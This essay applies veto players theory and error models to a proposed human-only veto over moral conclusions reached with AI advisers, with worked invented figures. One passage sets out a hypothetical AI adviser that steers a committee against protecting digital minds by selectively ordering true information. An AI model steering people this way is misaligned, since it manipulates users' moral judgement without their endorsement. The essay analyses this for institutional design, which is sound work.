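# Veto players theory and a human-only veto in AI-assisted moral reflection

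## Moral reflection with AI advisers and the proposal of a human-only veto

Veto players theory, developed by the political scientist George Tsebelis, seeks to explain why some governments change their laws easily and others hardly at all. A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is required for a change, such as a president who must sign a bill or a second chamber that must pass it. If the veto players fail to agree, the status quo stays in force. Tsebelis argues that adding a veto player either shrinks the set of possible changes or leaves it the same.

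Tsebelis wrote about legislatures, presidents and parties, but his argument applies to any procedure that requires several actors to agree. If people come to rely on AI systems for moral advice, a cautious society might want to require the agreement of a body of people who deliberate without AI before any moral conclusion takes effect. That body would be another veto player. It could protect people from misleading advice, but it could also keep humanity committed to today's moral opinions, including mistaken ones.

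### The long reflection

The proposal belongs to a discussion that the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill began about what humanity should do before it makes irreversible decisions. In *The Precipice*, Ord sets out a three-phase strategy, which the online commentary *what is existential security* quotes. Humanity first reduces the risk of its own ruin to a lasting low level, then takes time to work out what it wants, and only then sets about achieving it. Ord calls the middle phase the Long Reflection. MacAskill uses the term for a stable condition in which people are safe from calamity and can debate the nature of the good life. In a passage in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he presents it as an ideal to aim for.

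The case for waiting rests largely on humanity's record of moral error. According to the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, people might have taken slavery with them if they had settled other star systems a few hundred years ago. Sixty years ago they would have taken racial segregation, and today they might take factory farming. Earlier societies also believed that they had avoided serious moral error.

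MacAskill at first spoke of ten thousand years of debate or more, a short time compared with the billions of years that might follow. Few people expect the world to pause for so long, and Ord has explained that he did not mean the proposal as an exact plan. A newer view is that no such pause is needed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI, describes how AI systems could compress a great deal of intellectual progress into a short time once they can do the work of human researchers. *For A Deep Reflection* applies this to ethics, arguing that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided people could in a thousand. It calls this shorter version the "Deep Reflection".

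A reader's reply to that essay raises two objections that bear on the veto. The first is that humanity might perish while it reflects, which limits how long anyone should be willing to wait. The second is that long chains of reasoning, moral or otherwise, go wrong when nobody tests the steps against experience, so it may be better to reflect while acting. Compression strengthens the second objection, since advisers could lengthen the chain much faster than people could try out its conclusions. MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one candidate among several. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* he includes it in the broader idea of "viatopia", a state of society from which a very good future is likely and a terrible one unlikely.

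### Advisers and steering

In a compressed reflection, AI advisers would do most of the intellectual work. They would forecast the effects of a policy, check arguments, point out contradictions in a person's beliefs and raise objections that nobody had thought of. Forethought expects such systems to help people reason about ethics and perhaps to reason about it better than they do. In MacAskill's early picture, machines supplied the arguments and people made the judgements.

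That division is only as good as the material people use to judge. Steering means moving people's moral conclusions by means they would not endorse if they saw them, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a committee of ten is deciding whether AI systems that show signs of feeling deserve legal protection, and its adviser comes from a firm that rents out such systems. Forethought warns that firms of this kind will have a commercial motive to train their systems to deny being sentient or to disagree with the idea of digital rights. In this example, the adviser acquired that slant in training, though nobody at the firm meant to influence the committee.

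Every statement the adviser makes is true, but each briefing opens with the cost of protection and leaves the evidence of suffering to the last page. Members who doubt the case for protection receive two studies that support their doubts, while members who sympathise with it receive two objections. Seven members favoured protection at the start, and three do after forty sessions. Suppose the committee reads a log of how the adviser sorted its material. The adviser steered the members if they say they would never have accepted briefings on those terms, but persuaded them if they find that the arguments would have convinced them in any order.

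A benevolent adviser can raise the same difficulty. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill hopes for AI advisers of good character that would push back on a user where appropriate, "gently guiding the user to have more enlightened aims". On the definition above, whether such guidance counts as steering depends on what the user would think of the method.

The committee in the example also shows that a veto cannot correct steering towards the values people already have. Its members drifted towards doing nothing, so they will never send on a proposal for a second body to block. Such drift is plausible. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that AI systems learn the moral blind spots of their time from their training data and can then reinforce them in users.

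### The two bodies

The assisted body consists of people who reach moral conclusions with the help of AI advisers. The unassisted body consists of people who deliberate on the same proposals without AI advisers. The unassisted body then accepts or rejects each proposal that the assisted body approves, and a rejection is final for that proposal. This power to reject proposals is the unassisted veto.

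Both bodies are veto players, so a proposal can pass only if both prefer it to the status quo. Tsebelis calls the set of such proposals the winset. But the unassisted body cannot write or amend proposals, so the assisted body is the agenda setter, the player who chooses which proposal the others accept or reject.

Using AI advisers while reserving a veto for humans lies between two simpler arrangements. People could keep AI out of moral deliberation altogether, or they could hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on ethics, as *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes. MacAskill guesses that society is more likely to fail by relying too little on AI advice than by relying too much. Forethought gives a reason to take this guess seriously for a body that deliberates without AI: people who know that machines can argue skilfully for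 anything may become more suspicious of all arguments, including good ones.

Keeping AI's influence out of the unassisted body would also be difficult. Its members would read news that AI systems helped write and talk to friends who consult an AI adviser every day, and the proposal before them would itself come out of AI-assisted work. Rules can keep advisers out of the room, but the members would still have grown up around them.

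### Moral progress and value lock-in

Those who hope for a moral reflection and those who fear a veto both assume that morals can improve. Qiu and colleagues define moral progress as societal improvement in moral beliefs and practices, and give the abolition of slavery as an example. Calling a change an improvement requires a standard. Moral realists, who hold that there are moral truths, can say that beliefs improve as they come closer to those truths.

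People who doubt that moral truths exist can still have reason to reflect. *For A Deep Reflection* compares morality with beauty, arguing that someone who thinks beauty is subjective can still expect careful thought to help make the universe more beautiful. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, if there are no moral facts, decisions should follow a kind of parliament in which each moral theory holds as many seats as people would give it after ideal reflection.

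Both camps can use the same working definition. A change is moral progress if the people it affects would prefer it to what it replaced after learning more of the facts, hearing the strongest objections and thinking without pressure, and harmful if they would then want the old arrangement back. Nobody can observe such reflection directly, and different ways of conducting it might lead to different conclusions. The closest observable sign is whether people keep a change after living with it, which is informative only while they are free to undo it.

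Value lock-in is a state in which one set of values stays in force for a very long time and nobody can revise it. *Here Are The Pathways*, an online essay on how lock-in might come about, puts the time scale at centuries, millennia or longer. Qiu and colleagues use the term more loosely to mean the entrenchment of biased beliefs across a society, and think that existing AI systems already pose this risk.

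Lock-in in the strict sense has been rare because supporters waver, rulers die and later generations think differently. AI could remove some of these obstacles. Forethought observes that a regime could store its values in AI systems and copy them unchanged, as people have long copied scriptures and constitutions. Two states could have machines enforce a treaty even after both regretted it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes other events that could fix the course of the future, including the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. Lock-in does not require bad intentions. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that locking in even today's best guesses would risk preserving errors that nobody can yet see.

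### Two proposals

How much a veto can do depends on what it blocks, and two invented proposals mark the extremes.

Proposal A is reversible. The assisted body recommends ten years of legal protection for a class of digital minds (minds that run on computers). Their owners must switch them off if the minds ask, and may not do anything to them that amounts to torture. After ten years the protection lapses unless both bodies renew it. The time limit follows MacAskill's suggestion that major new laws should expire unless lawmakers reauthorise them, especially where nobody yet has the wisdom to decide well. One of his examples is the rights of AI systems. His precedent is Intelsat, an international satellite network project that the participating states founded on interim agreements. They began negotiating definitive agreements five years later.

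The law in proposal A is easier to reverse than its effects. Ten years of protection would create habits and interests, and perhaps many more digital minds. Forethought also notes that granting too many rights too early could raise the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

Proposal B is a permanent, machine-enforced rule that would give every person alive on a certain date an equal share of the resources of space. The Sun gives off more than a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and Forethought estimates that humanity could possibly reach some ten billion galaxies. Star systems look easier to defend than to attack, so whoever receives them first could hold them indefinitely. Adopting the rule would therefore permanently settle whether later generations have a claim, whether digital people have one, and whether an owner may use a share to create beings that suffer.

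### What a veto leaves in place

If the unassisted body rejects a proposal, the status quo stays in force. That phrase can describe three very different situations.

A veto often means that present practice continues. After a veto of proposal A, owners go on treating digital minds as property. If those minds can suffer, the suffering continues and grows with their number. The members who voted no may feel that they have merely declined to decide, but their vote keeps one answer to the moral question in force.

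A veto can also postpone an irreversible decision. If a treaty forbids anyone to claim resources beyond the solar system until both bodies agree on a rule, vetoing proposal B keeps every option open but causes delay. MacAskill favours treaty clauses roughly like this, which would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement.

In the remaining situation, AI systems continue under their old instructions. For example, such systems might already allocate computing power under instructions that class digital minds as equipment. The assisted body votes to amend the instructions and the unassisted body refuses. The systems continue to apply the old rule, perhaps to ten times as many minds as before and to kinds of mind that its drafters never imagined. Although the wording stays the same, its effects move further every year from anything people approved. If the systems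 also hold firmly to the values their makers gave them, repeated refusals could cause lock-in without anyone voting for it.

Which of these applies can reverse the effect of a vote. If no treaty is in place when proposal B comes up, MacAskill thinks the allocation of space will probably follow "seizers keepers", where whichever country or company arrives first keeps what it takes. If the unassisted body then rejects a permanent rule because it wants more time, the likely result is a permanent division of space that neither body chose. So a veto preserves the power to decide later only if some other arrangement keeps the decision open. Expiry clauses also change a veto's effect. In the first year of proposal A, the unassisted body's refusal would have kept the minds unprotected, but in the tenth year the same refusal can end their protection.

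### Protection or freezing

There are two competing predictions about how people would use a veto without AI assistance. On the protection view, people who have had no contact with the AI advisers notice when a conclusion does not follow from anything they could accept, so they block harmful proposals much more often than good ones. They also reject some good proposals, mostly because these are unfamiliar, but accept them when they are proposed again with a better explanation. On the freezing view, members judge a proposal by how far it is from what they already believe. They are therefore as likely to reject a good proposal as a harmful one that departs equally far from their present values, and their refusals last.

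We cannot decide between these views by counting the harmful changes that a veto stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assisted body approves 100 proposals, 20 harmful and 80 good by the definition of progress above. Two unassisted bodies each block the same 16 harmful proposals, but the first also blocks 8 of the good ones and the second blocks 64. The first therefore blocks 80 per cent of harmful proposals and 10 per cent of good ones. The second blocks 80 per cent of each, so it has shown no ability to tell them apart.

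The later history of the rejected good proposals and the gap between those two rates would therefore distinguish the two predictions. The veto protects if the gap is wide and most of those proposals pass within a few years, but it freezes change if the gap is narrow and they stay blocked. A body that blocks almost nothing would support neither prediction.

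## Spatial theory: how one more veto shrinks the set of possible changes

How often an unassisted body blocks good and harmful proposals depends first on which proposals its members could accept. Political scientists used to compare governments' institutions in pairs, such as presidents with parliaments or one legislative chamber with two. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, instead compared them all by their capacity to change policy, which he explained by which players can refuse a change. His method needs only a list of those players and their positions, so it also works for a body that does not exist yet.

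### Positions on a line

Spatial theory represents each possible arrangement as a point, on a line if only one issue is at stake, and on a plane or in a higher-dimensional space if there are several. Each player has an ideal point, the arrangement it would choose if it could decide alone, and prefers points closer to that ideal. On a line, a player with its ideal at 4 likes 3 and 5 equally and prefers both to 0. A player with ideal i who faces a status quo q accepts everything between q and 2i − q, the point equally far from i on the other side.

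A change needs the consent of every veto player, so it must lie in the winset, the overlap of all their acceptable ranges. An additional player can remove points from this overlap but cannot add any, which is enough to prove Tsebelis's central proposition about added veto players.

Suppose the assisted body has two chambers, and both must approve a proposal. The line measures legal protection for digital minds, and the numbers are invented. Present practice, under which owners treat the minds as property, is at 0. Proposal A, which includes a ban on torture and a right to be switched off, is at 4, and the full set of rights that people have is at 10. Negative numbers mean even fewer limits on owners than today. One chamber's ideal is 6 and the other's is 10. The first accepts anything between 0 and 12 and the second anything between 0 and 20, so the winset runs from 0 to 12.

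The effect of adding an unassisted body with a veto depends on its ideal point. If its ideal is 8, it accepts everything from 0 to 16, which includes every change the chambers agree on, so its veto has no effect. If its ideal is 4, it accepts nothing beyond 8, and the winset shrinks to the range from 0 to 8. If its ideal is 2, the winset shrinks to the range from 0 to 4. If its ideal is −1, it accepts only a move down while the chambers accept only a move up, so no change is possible.

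| Ideal of the unassisted body | Winset | Core | Result if the chamber at 10 proposes | Result if the unassisted body proposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no such body | 0 to 12 | 6 to 10 | 10 | – |
| 8 | 0 to 12 | 6 to 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 to 8 | 4 to 10 | just under 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 2 to 10 | just under 4 | 2 |
| −1 | empty | −1 to 10 | 0 stays | 0 stays |

The table's third column gives the core, the set of positions that cannot change once reached. With the two chambers alone, the core runs from 6 to 10, because within that range the chamber at 6 rejects any move up and the chamber at 10 rejects any move down. Adding a body at 4 extends the core down to 4. If society were at 5, for example, both chambers would prefer to move to 6, but the new body would block them. Each status quo has its own winset, and the core is the set of all status quos whose winset is empty.

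Tsebelis (2025) notes in *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* that lawyers use "core" to mean the articles of a constitution that nobody may amend. The core in his sense depends on the players' views as well as on the rules, so it isn't written in any document. For example, a constitution that can be amended by a simple majority still has a core if three parties, none with a majority, cannot agree.

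In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines policy stability as the impossibility of significant departures from the status quo and measures it by the size of the winset. A small winset contains few alternatives to the status quo, so an outside constraint such as a treaty or a budget is more likely to rule out all of them. If changing the rules takes effort, the players may also keep the existing rules when only slight changes are available.

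### Which new vetoes matter

The body at 8 is a case of absorption, in which the existing players already rule out everything the new one would refuse. Tsebelis (2000) proved in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* that this happens on any number of issues whenever the new player's ideal lies between those of the existing players, or inside the shape they enclose. Suppose the existing players all prefer some alternative X to the status quo, and the new player does not. The existing players' ideals then all lie on X's side of the boundary that runs halfway between X and the status quo, at right angles to the line joining them. The new player's ideal does not lie on that side, so it cannot be between the others or inside the shape they enclose.

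A body that is not absorbed may still block nothing today. An unassisted body with its ideal at 25 would accept anything from 0 to 50, so it would not hinder a first step away from present practice. But if the status quo were 14, both chambers would want to move lower and the body at 25 would refuse. An unassisted body with more radical morals than the assisted one would block a change only when the assisted body wanted to move back.

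Tsebelis names three causes of policy stability: the number of veto players, the distance between their positions and the cohesion within each. Number alone matters little. In the example, adding ten unassisted bodies at 8 would leave the winset unchanged, while adding a single one at −1 would block every change. Distance matters much more. Once the body's ideal falls below 6, each further unit towards 0 lowers the top of the winset by two units.

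This makes a protective veto hard to design. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis recalls the argument of James Madison, a framer of the United States constitution, that two chambers are less likely to join in "sinister combinations" the more they differ. An unassisted body that thinks like the assisted body adds no check, because the existing chambers already block whatever it would block. But the further its views lie from the assisted body's toward the status quo, the fewer changes can pass, good or bad.

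### Who makes the proposal

Inside the winset, the result depends on who chooses the proposal. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller 2017) models a legislature and a president who can only accept or refuse its bills. The legislature works out which bills the president would prefer to the status quo and passes the one it likes best. If the president would veto its ideal bill, it passes one the president only slightly prefers to the status quo.

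With the unassisted body at 4, the chamber at 10 will propose something just under 8. The body accepts, because that is slightly closer to its ideal than 0 is. It gains almost nothing by its own standard, while the chamber at 10 gets an outcome about 2 from its ideal. If the unassisted body makes the proposal instead, with the same players and vetoes, it proposes 4, which both chambers prefer to 0.

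Once the status quo is 8, nobody can correct it, because the chamber at 6 wants to move it down, the chamber at 10 wants to move it up, and each blocks the other. The unassisted body would much rather have 4, but its consent was needed only to leave 0 and gives it no way to get from 8 to 4. A veto thus protects its holder against results it considers worse than the status quo, but gives it no control over the direction of change unless it can also propose.

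The body would also do better if it could commit itself beforehand to rejecting everything except 4, because both chambers would then settle for 4. Miller finds it unclear how a president could make such a threat believable, since when the moment came he would rather have 7 than 0. The body would get 4 as well if it could amend any proposal it received and its version were final. But the power to amend can backfire when the body wants more change than a chamber does. If the body's ideal is 14, the chamber at 6 will never send a proposal that the body could turn into 14, because that chamber likes 14 even less than 0. Present practice then stays in force, although all three players prefer 6 to it.

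In Miller's model a president rarely has to veto anything, because a legislature that knows which bills he would veto does not pursue them. An unassisted body that rejects one proposal in a hundred may therefore constrain the assisted body severely or not at all. Its voting record looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing which proposals the assisted body held back because it expected a veto.

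Who gets to propose matters less as the winset gets smaller. In the example, it determines whether the outcome is 4 or almost 8 when the body's ideal is 4, and whether it is 2 or almost 4 when the ideal is 2. When the ideal is −1, it makes no difference. Tsebelis makes the general claim that the agenda setter has less power when policy is more stable.

### Two issues at once

Moral questions rarely come up one at a time. Suppose the assisted body, now acting as one player, mainly wants protection for digital minds, and the unassisted body mainly wants to reserve the resources of space for later generations. Each issue is one axis of a plane. A player accepts any point closer to its ideal than the status quo is, so the changes it accepts fill a circle centred on its ideal, with the status quo on its edge.

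Let both ideals be equally far from the status quo, at a distance d, and let t be the angle between the directions in which the two bodies want to go. The circles cross at the status quo and at one other point. A straight line between the two crossing points cuts the overlap into two equal caps. Each cap is a slice of a circle with the angle π − t, less a triangle, and has the area d²(π − t − sin t)/2. Doubling this and dividing by the area of a full circle, πd², gives the share of the assisted body's acceptable changes that survive the new veto:

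share = 1 − (t + sin t)/π, with t in radians.

The distance d cancels, so the share depends only on the angle. The furthest change that both bodies accept lies at the second crossing point, 2d·cos(t/2) from the status quo. Without the unassisted body, the furthest acceptable change was 2d away.

| Angle between the two directions | Share of acceptable changes that survives | Furthest remaining change, compared with no veto |
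|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees | 67% | 97% |
| 60 degrees | 39% | 87% |
| 90 degrees | 18% | 71% |
| 120 degrees | 6% | 50% |

At 90 degrees, the two bodies care about different issues and are not opponents, but the veto still removes more than four-fifths of the changes the assisted body could have made alone. A proposal that helps digital minds but does nothing for later generations moves policy away from the unassisted body's ideal, and one that goes too far on both issues overshoots. The remaining proposals form a strip of bargains that give each body some of what it wants.

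The last column shows that the winset's size is an imperfect measure of stability. Tsebelis argues that a small winset rules out major changes, which is true when a veto player's ideal is close to the status quo, because that player's circle is then small. But when the ideals are far from the status quo in different directions, the veto removes most of the possible changes and still leaves some large ones, all of them package deals.

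The proposer has the advantage here too. If d is 10 (an invented value) and the angle is 90 degrees, the assisted body can get the unassisted body to accept a proposal as close as about 4 from the assisted body's ideal. The unassisted body stays 10 from its own ideal.

Packages also let the assisted body attach something unwelcome to something the other body badly wants. For example, it might combine a ban on torturing digital minds with a permanent division of space. Miller describes the same tactic being used against American presidents, who can only sign or reject a whole bill. One suggested remedy is an item veto, which lets a president strike out parts of a bill and sign the rest. An unassisted body with that power could accept the ban and refuse the division.

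### A body with many members

So far the unassisted body has had a single ideal point, as one person might. A body that votes by majority has no such point, but it behaves roughly as if it had one near the middle of its members. That point is the centre of the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every line with a majority of the members on it or to one side and a majority on it or to the other. If the status quo is at distance d from the centre of the yolk and the yolk has radius r, every change that a majority accepts lies within d + 2r of that centre.

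Cohesion, Tsebelis's third cause of stability, affects stability through the size of the yolk. A divided body has a larger yolk than one whose members agree closely, because different majorities can form around different proposals, so it may accept changes that a single person at its centre would refuse. A larger yolk makes a larger winset possible but does not guarantee one. The yolk usually shrinks as the number of members with distinct positions grows, so an assembly of several hundred acts almost like one player.

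A majority-voting body is also less stable than a single player. Tsebelis shows that when such a body decides two issues together, it usually has no core, because some majority prefers an alternative to any position it reaches. The body can therefore undo its own decisions. When two bodies must agree, a core can exist even if both vote by simple majority, as he calculates for the Italian parliament. An unassisted veto might therefore create positions that cannot be changed where the assisted body alone had none.

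The voting threshold matters at least as much as the members' opinions. Suppose an unassisted body of seven has members at −2, −1, 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, and the status quo is 0. If four must approve a change, the member at 2 is decisive and the body accepts anything up to 4. If five must approve, the member at 1 is decisive and the limit drops to 2. If six must approve, the member at −1 has to agree, so nothing can pass.

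A rule can also count the votes against a proposal. If blocking takes five votes, a proposal fails only when the member at 4 also opposes it, so the body lets through anything up to 8. The same seven people permit no change, a modest change or a large one, depending on how many votes the rules require to pass or block a proposal.

With seven members, requiring a majority to approve a change and requiring a majority to block it give the same result as long as everyone votes. The two rules can give different results when members are undecided, which may be common on a hard moral question. Suppose the proposal is 3 and the members at 1 and 4 are undecided, leaving three members in favour and two against. The proposal fails if approval requires four votes, but passes if blocking requires four. Undecided members in effect support the status quo under the approval rule and the assisted body under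 the blocking rule. Tsebelis mentions that some constitutions use the blocking rule for government bills by counting abstentions in favour.

The European Union's rules show how much voting thresholds can affect a body's ability to make decisions. Tsebelis (2005), in *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs*, calculated the share of possible coalitions among 25 member states that could pass a decision in the Council of Ministers. Under the Treaty of Nice, the share was 3.6 per cent. A convention on a new constitution proposed lower thresholds, which would have raised it to 22.5 per cent. The governments settled on a text that gave 10.1 per cent and required at least four countries to block a decision, so that three large ones could not do so alone. The calculation treats every coalition as equally likely and, as Tsebelis concedes, ignores what the countries want.

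A body that looks like a single veto player can contain several. Tsebelis compares a parliament of five equal parties, any three of which can pass a law, with the same parliament under a stable coalition of three. Under the coalition, each partner can refuse, so the winset shrinks to what all three accept. Similarly, an unassisted body that gave a religious community, a region and a generation each the right to object would add three vetoes rather than one.

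### Adding a second route

Tsebelis states that adding a constraint to the decision rules never makes the core smaller, and adding an alternative route to approval never makes it larger. Either addition may leave the core unchanged, depending on the players' positions.

Suppose the unassisted body is at −1, so the core is −1 to 10 and the status quo stays at 0. The constitution then lets the chambers call a referendum if the unassisted body refuses a change. Suppose the voters' ideal is 3, which gives that route a core of 3 to 10. A position is now stable only if neither route can change it, so the combined core is also 3 to 10, and society can move from 0 to any position up to 6. If the voters were at −4, the new route would be harder than the old one and the core would stay at −1 to 10.

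The assisted body will choose whichever route is easier. In a French example from Tsebelis, President Mitterrand refused to sign ordinances that the right-wing majority had prepared, so the majority passed the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Tsebelis also quotes a warning from the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, that governments without the qualified majority they need in parliament may be tempted to call a referendum. In a moral reflection, a referendum among voters who consult AI advisers every day would weaken the unassisted body's control and allow whoever steers the advisers to bypass it.

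### When views or circumstances change

A veto preserves the status quo only as long as the veto holder objects to the proposed changes. In the example, the body at −1 blocks every change. But its members might spend some years among digital minds, hear better arguments and come to think that the minds deserve a little protection. If that moves their ideal point to 3, the body will accept anything up to 6, and the winset will reopen from 0 to 6 without anyone changing the rules or overriding anyone else.

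In spatial terms, the protection view holds that the unassisted body's ideal point shifts when its members hear good reasons, while the freezing view holds that it stays near the status quo whatever they hear. Small shifts do not help, because a body that moves from −1 to −0.5 still refuses everything the chambers want. Tsebelis gives a two-issue example in which the status quo cannot move when one of three veto players changes its mind, but can move when that player is replaced. Regularly replacing an unassisted body's members might therefore allow change where persuasion does not, if the new members think differently.

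High thresholds slow this process down because change then depends on the legislators who move least. Tsebelis describes seven legislators in a row, whose society shifts so far to the right that three of them end up beyond the old political spectrum. The two at the left end do not move. If five of the seven must approve, the law can move only as far as the third legislator from the left has, which is a short way. If six must approve, the second legislator must also consent, and because that legislator has not moved, the law cannot change.

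How far the assisted chambers have moved does not affect the next decision. If AI advisers moved them from 6 and 10 to 60 and 100, an unassisted body at 4 would still accept nothing above 8. However, the core would then extend from 4 to 100, and any position reached within it would be fixed until someone's views changed again.

A body can also come to regret its consent as it learns more. Suppose it agreed to a protection level of almost 8, then moved its ideal from 4 to 2 after seeing the results. The chamber with its ideal at 10 still refuses to go down, so the protection stays at almost 8. If the law expires after ten years, as under proposal A, the default returns to 0 and the body will accept no renewal above 4.

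Steering can move the body in the same way as learning. If news and conversation shaped by AI shift its ideal point from 4 to 7, the chambers absorb the body and the winset widens from 8 back to 12. The positions would be the same if the members had thought harder and reached a wiser view, so we can tell the two cases apart only by looking at how they changed their minds.

The status quo can move too. Tsebelis remarks that "default solution" would be the more accurate term, because what follows a failure to agree may be worse than what came before. Suppose AI systems apply an old rule to so many new minds that its effect drifts from 0 to −5. The body at −1, which refused every change from 0, now accepts anything up to 3. The chamber at 10 will offer it just under 3, and it will agree, although it would have preferred the original 0. Its veto no longer protects it because the alternative got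 worse. Miller similarly finds that when the status quo is very far from what a president wants, his veto may not influence the outcome at all, even if he greatly dislikes the result. Whoever controls what happens after a refusal therefore has a lot of control over the veto holder.

People and systems that interpret the rules also gain from a veto. Tsebelis argues that when two bodies can hardly ever agree, judges and officials can read the law as they like without fear that the legislature will overrule them. If the formal rule stays at 0 but the AI systems that apply it come to interpret it as 5, the chambers at 6 and 10 will not correct them, because they prefer 5 to 0. The body at −1 cannot correct them alone, and it could not veto the change because the change never came before it as a proposal. A wide core may thus keep AI out of the decision while giving it more freedom in carrying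 the decision out.

### What the geometry assumes

Ganghof and Schulze explain in *Institutionen und Vetospieler* that, in the pure theory, every actor has complete information and consistently pursues its own ideal point. Neither condition would hold well in a moral reflection. A veto protects its holder only against proposals that the holder understands. A body whose ideal point is 4 refuses a proposal at 10, but accepts it if an AI-written summary makes it look like 7.

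The proposer's ignorance can instead prevent a change. If the chamber at 10 overestimates the body's tolerance and proposes 9, the body refuses and the status quo stays at 0, although everyone would have preferred 7. A second, lower offer could fix this. Miller expects players to miss such agreements more often the less they know about each other's preferences. AI advisers that could forecast the body's vote would prevent these failures. They would also let the chamber place every proposal at the limit of what the body will accept.

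Veto players' positions are hard to establish. Ganghof (2003) separates studies that assume what veto players want from studies that try to measure it. Parties publish programmes that give some evidence of their positions, but members of an unassisted body may have no opinion on the rights of digital minds until somebody proposes a law about them, and the wording of that law may help to form the opinion. An ideal point formed during the procedure cannot predict its outcome. Statistical studies can test whether governments with more veto players change policy less, but a positive result would not show that moral bodies have similarly stable positions.

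Tsebelis also takes no position on whether policy stability is desirable. He expects people to favour institutions that preserve the status quo if they like it, and institutions that can change it quickly if they don't. In his examples, stability is welcome once a country has established civil rights and unwelcome under the old regimes of France and South Africa.

A veto with the same geometry can therefore be good or bad. Suppose society starts at 0, the unassisted body's ideal is 2, and the chamber making the proposals prefers 10. With the veto, society ends up just under 4 instead of at 10. If people would settle on 10 after the kind of reflection that defines moral progress, the veto has prevented more than half of the improvement. If they would settle on 1, the veto has reduced the error from 9 units to about 3, but the body has still agreed to something worse than the starting point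 because its own ideal was mistaken too.

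## Models of error: harmful changes stopped against good changes lost

Spatial theory assumes that veto holders know what they want and understand what they vote on. Members of an unassisted body may do neither. They might reject a proposal they would have welcomed after longer thought, or accept one they come to regret. Their veto is then a second check, and its value depends on how many of the assisted body's mistakes it catches and how many mistakes of its own it adds.

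In *The Federalist 73*, published in 1788, Alexander Hamilton defended the American president's veto as a further examination of bills. Critics of the proposed constitution had objected that one man was unlikely to be wiser than a whole legislature. Hamilton replied that the president need not be wiser, because the legislature can err through faction, haste or a passing mood, and errors become rarer the more often people examine a measure and the more their situations differ.

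Hamilton conceded that whoever can prevent bad laws can also prevent good ones. He accepted this because he regarded constant changes of law as the worst fault of American government. The loss of a few good laws, he wrote, would be "amply compensated by the advantage of preventing a number of bad ones". He also expected presidents to use the veto too seldom rather than too often, since even the British king, with far more power and prestige, had not refused a bill for a long time.

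Hamilton's argument for the veto is weaker when applied to moral reflection. Someone who values stable laws gains a little from every veto, even a mistaken one, but if the status quo allows owners to torture digital minds, stability prolongs the harm. Hamilton also assumed that the veto would block few good laws and many bad ones. Whether it does depends on how many of each reach the veto holder and how well the holder can tell them apart.

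### Two approvals or one

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways for fallible judges to choose among projects, some profitable and others loss-making. Each judge accepts a project with a probability p that is higher for better projects. In a hierarchy, two judges examine a project in turn and both must accept it, so it passes with probability p². In a polyarchy, the paper's term for a market-like system, a project that one judge rejects goes to the other, and one acceptance is enough, so it passes with probability p + (1 − p)p, or 2p − p².

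Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two judges accepts 60 per cent of good projects and 30 per cent of bad ones. The hierarchy, where both judges must accept a project, accepts 36 per cent of the good projects and 9 per cent of the bad. The polyarchy, where either judge can accept it, accepts 84 per cent of the good and 51 per cent of the bad. The hierarchy accepts fewer of both wherever one draws the line between good and bad, because a second judge who can only refuse will refuse some of each.

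The two systems give different results only when the judges disagree. In a 1985 version of the paper, Sah and Stiglitz use this to choose between them. If projects with one acceptance and one rejection would lose money on average, the organisation should require both acceptances, and if they would make money, one should be enough. With the figures above, a good project gets a mixed review 48 per cent of the time and a bad one 42 per cent. So if good and bad projects are equally common and the gain from a good one equals the loss from a bad one, one acceptance should be enough.

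### What the veto stops and what it loses

An unassisted veto creates a hierarchy of two unequal judges. It changes the outcome only for proposals that the assisted body approves and the unassisted body rejects. In an invented example, the assisted body considers 100 proposals, of which 70 are good and 30 are harmful by the definition of progress above. Without steering, it approves 95 per cent of the good proposals and 20 per cent of the harmful ones. The unassisted body approves 60 per cent of the good proposals and 30 per cent of the harmful ones, and the two bodies make their errors independently.

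On average, 66.5 good and 6 harmful proposals then reach the unassisted body. It vetoes 70 per cent of the harmful ones (4.2) and 40 per cent of the good ones (26.6).

Now suppose that steering affects the assisted body. Half of its 100 proposals are harmful, and it approves 90 per cent of those and still 95 per cent of the good ones. The unassisted body receives 45 harmful and 47.5 good proposals and judges them as before. Its veto blocks 31.5 harmful changes and 19 good ones.

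| Who must approve | Good changes, no steering | Harmful changes, no steering | Good changes, steering | Harmful changes, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted body alone | 66.5 | 6 | 47.5 | 45 |
| Both bodies | 39.9 | 1.8 | 28.5 | 13.5 |
| Unassisted body alone | 42 | 9 | 30 | 15 |
| Either body | 68.6 | 13.2 | 49 | 46.5 |

When the AI steers the assisted body, including that body in the decision makes little difference as long as the unassisted body must agree. An assisted body that approves 95 per cent of good proposals and 90 per cent of harmful ones does little to screen them.

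Let s be the chance that the assisted body is steered, and c the cost of a harmful change, measured in units of the benefit of a good one. The veto's net effect is 4.2c − 26.6 without steering and 31.5c − 19 with it. The veto breaks even when

s(31.5c − 19) + (1 − s)(4.2c − 26.6) = 0, which gives s = (26.6 − 4.2c)/(27.3c + 7.6).

If a harmful change does as much harm as a good one does good (c = 1), the break-even chance of steering is 22.4/34.9, or about 64 per cent. It falls to 29 per cent if the harm is twice as large as the good, and to about 4 per cent if it is five times as large. The veto is worth having even if nobody is steering the advisers when c is above 6.3, and it is not worth having even if steering is certain when c is below 0.6.

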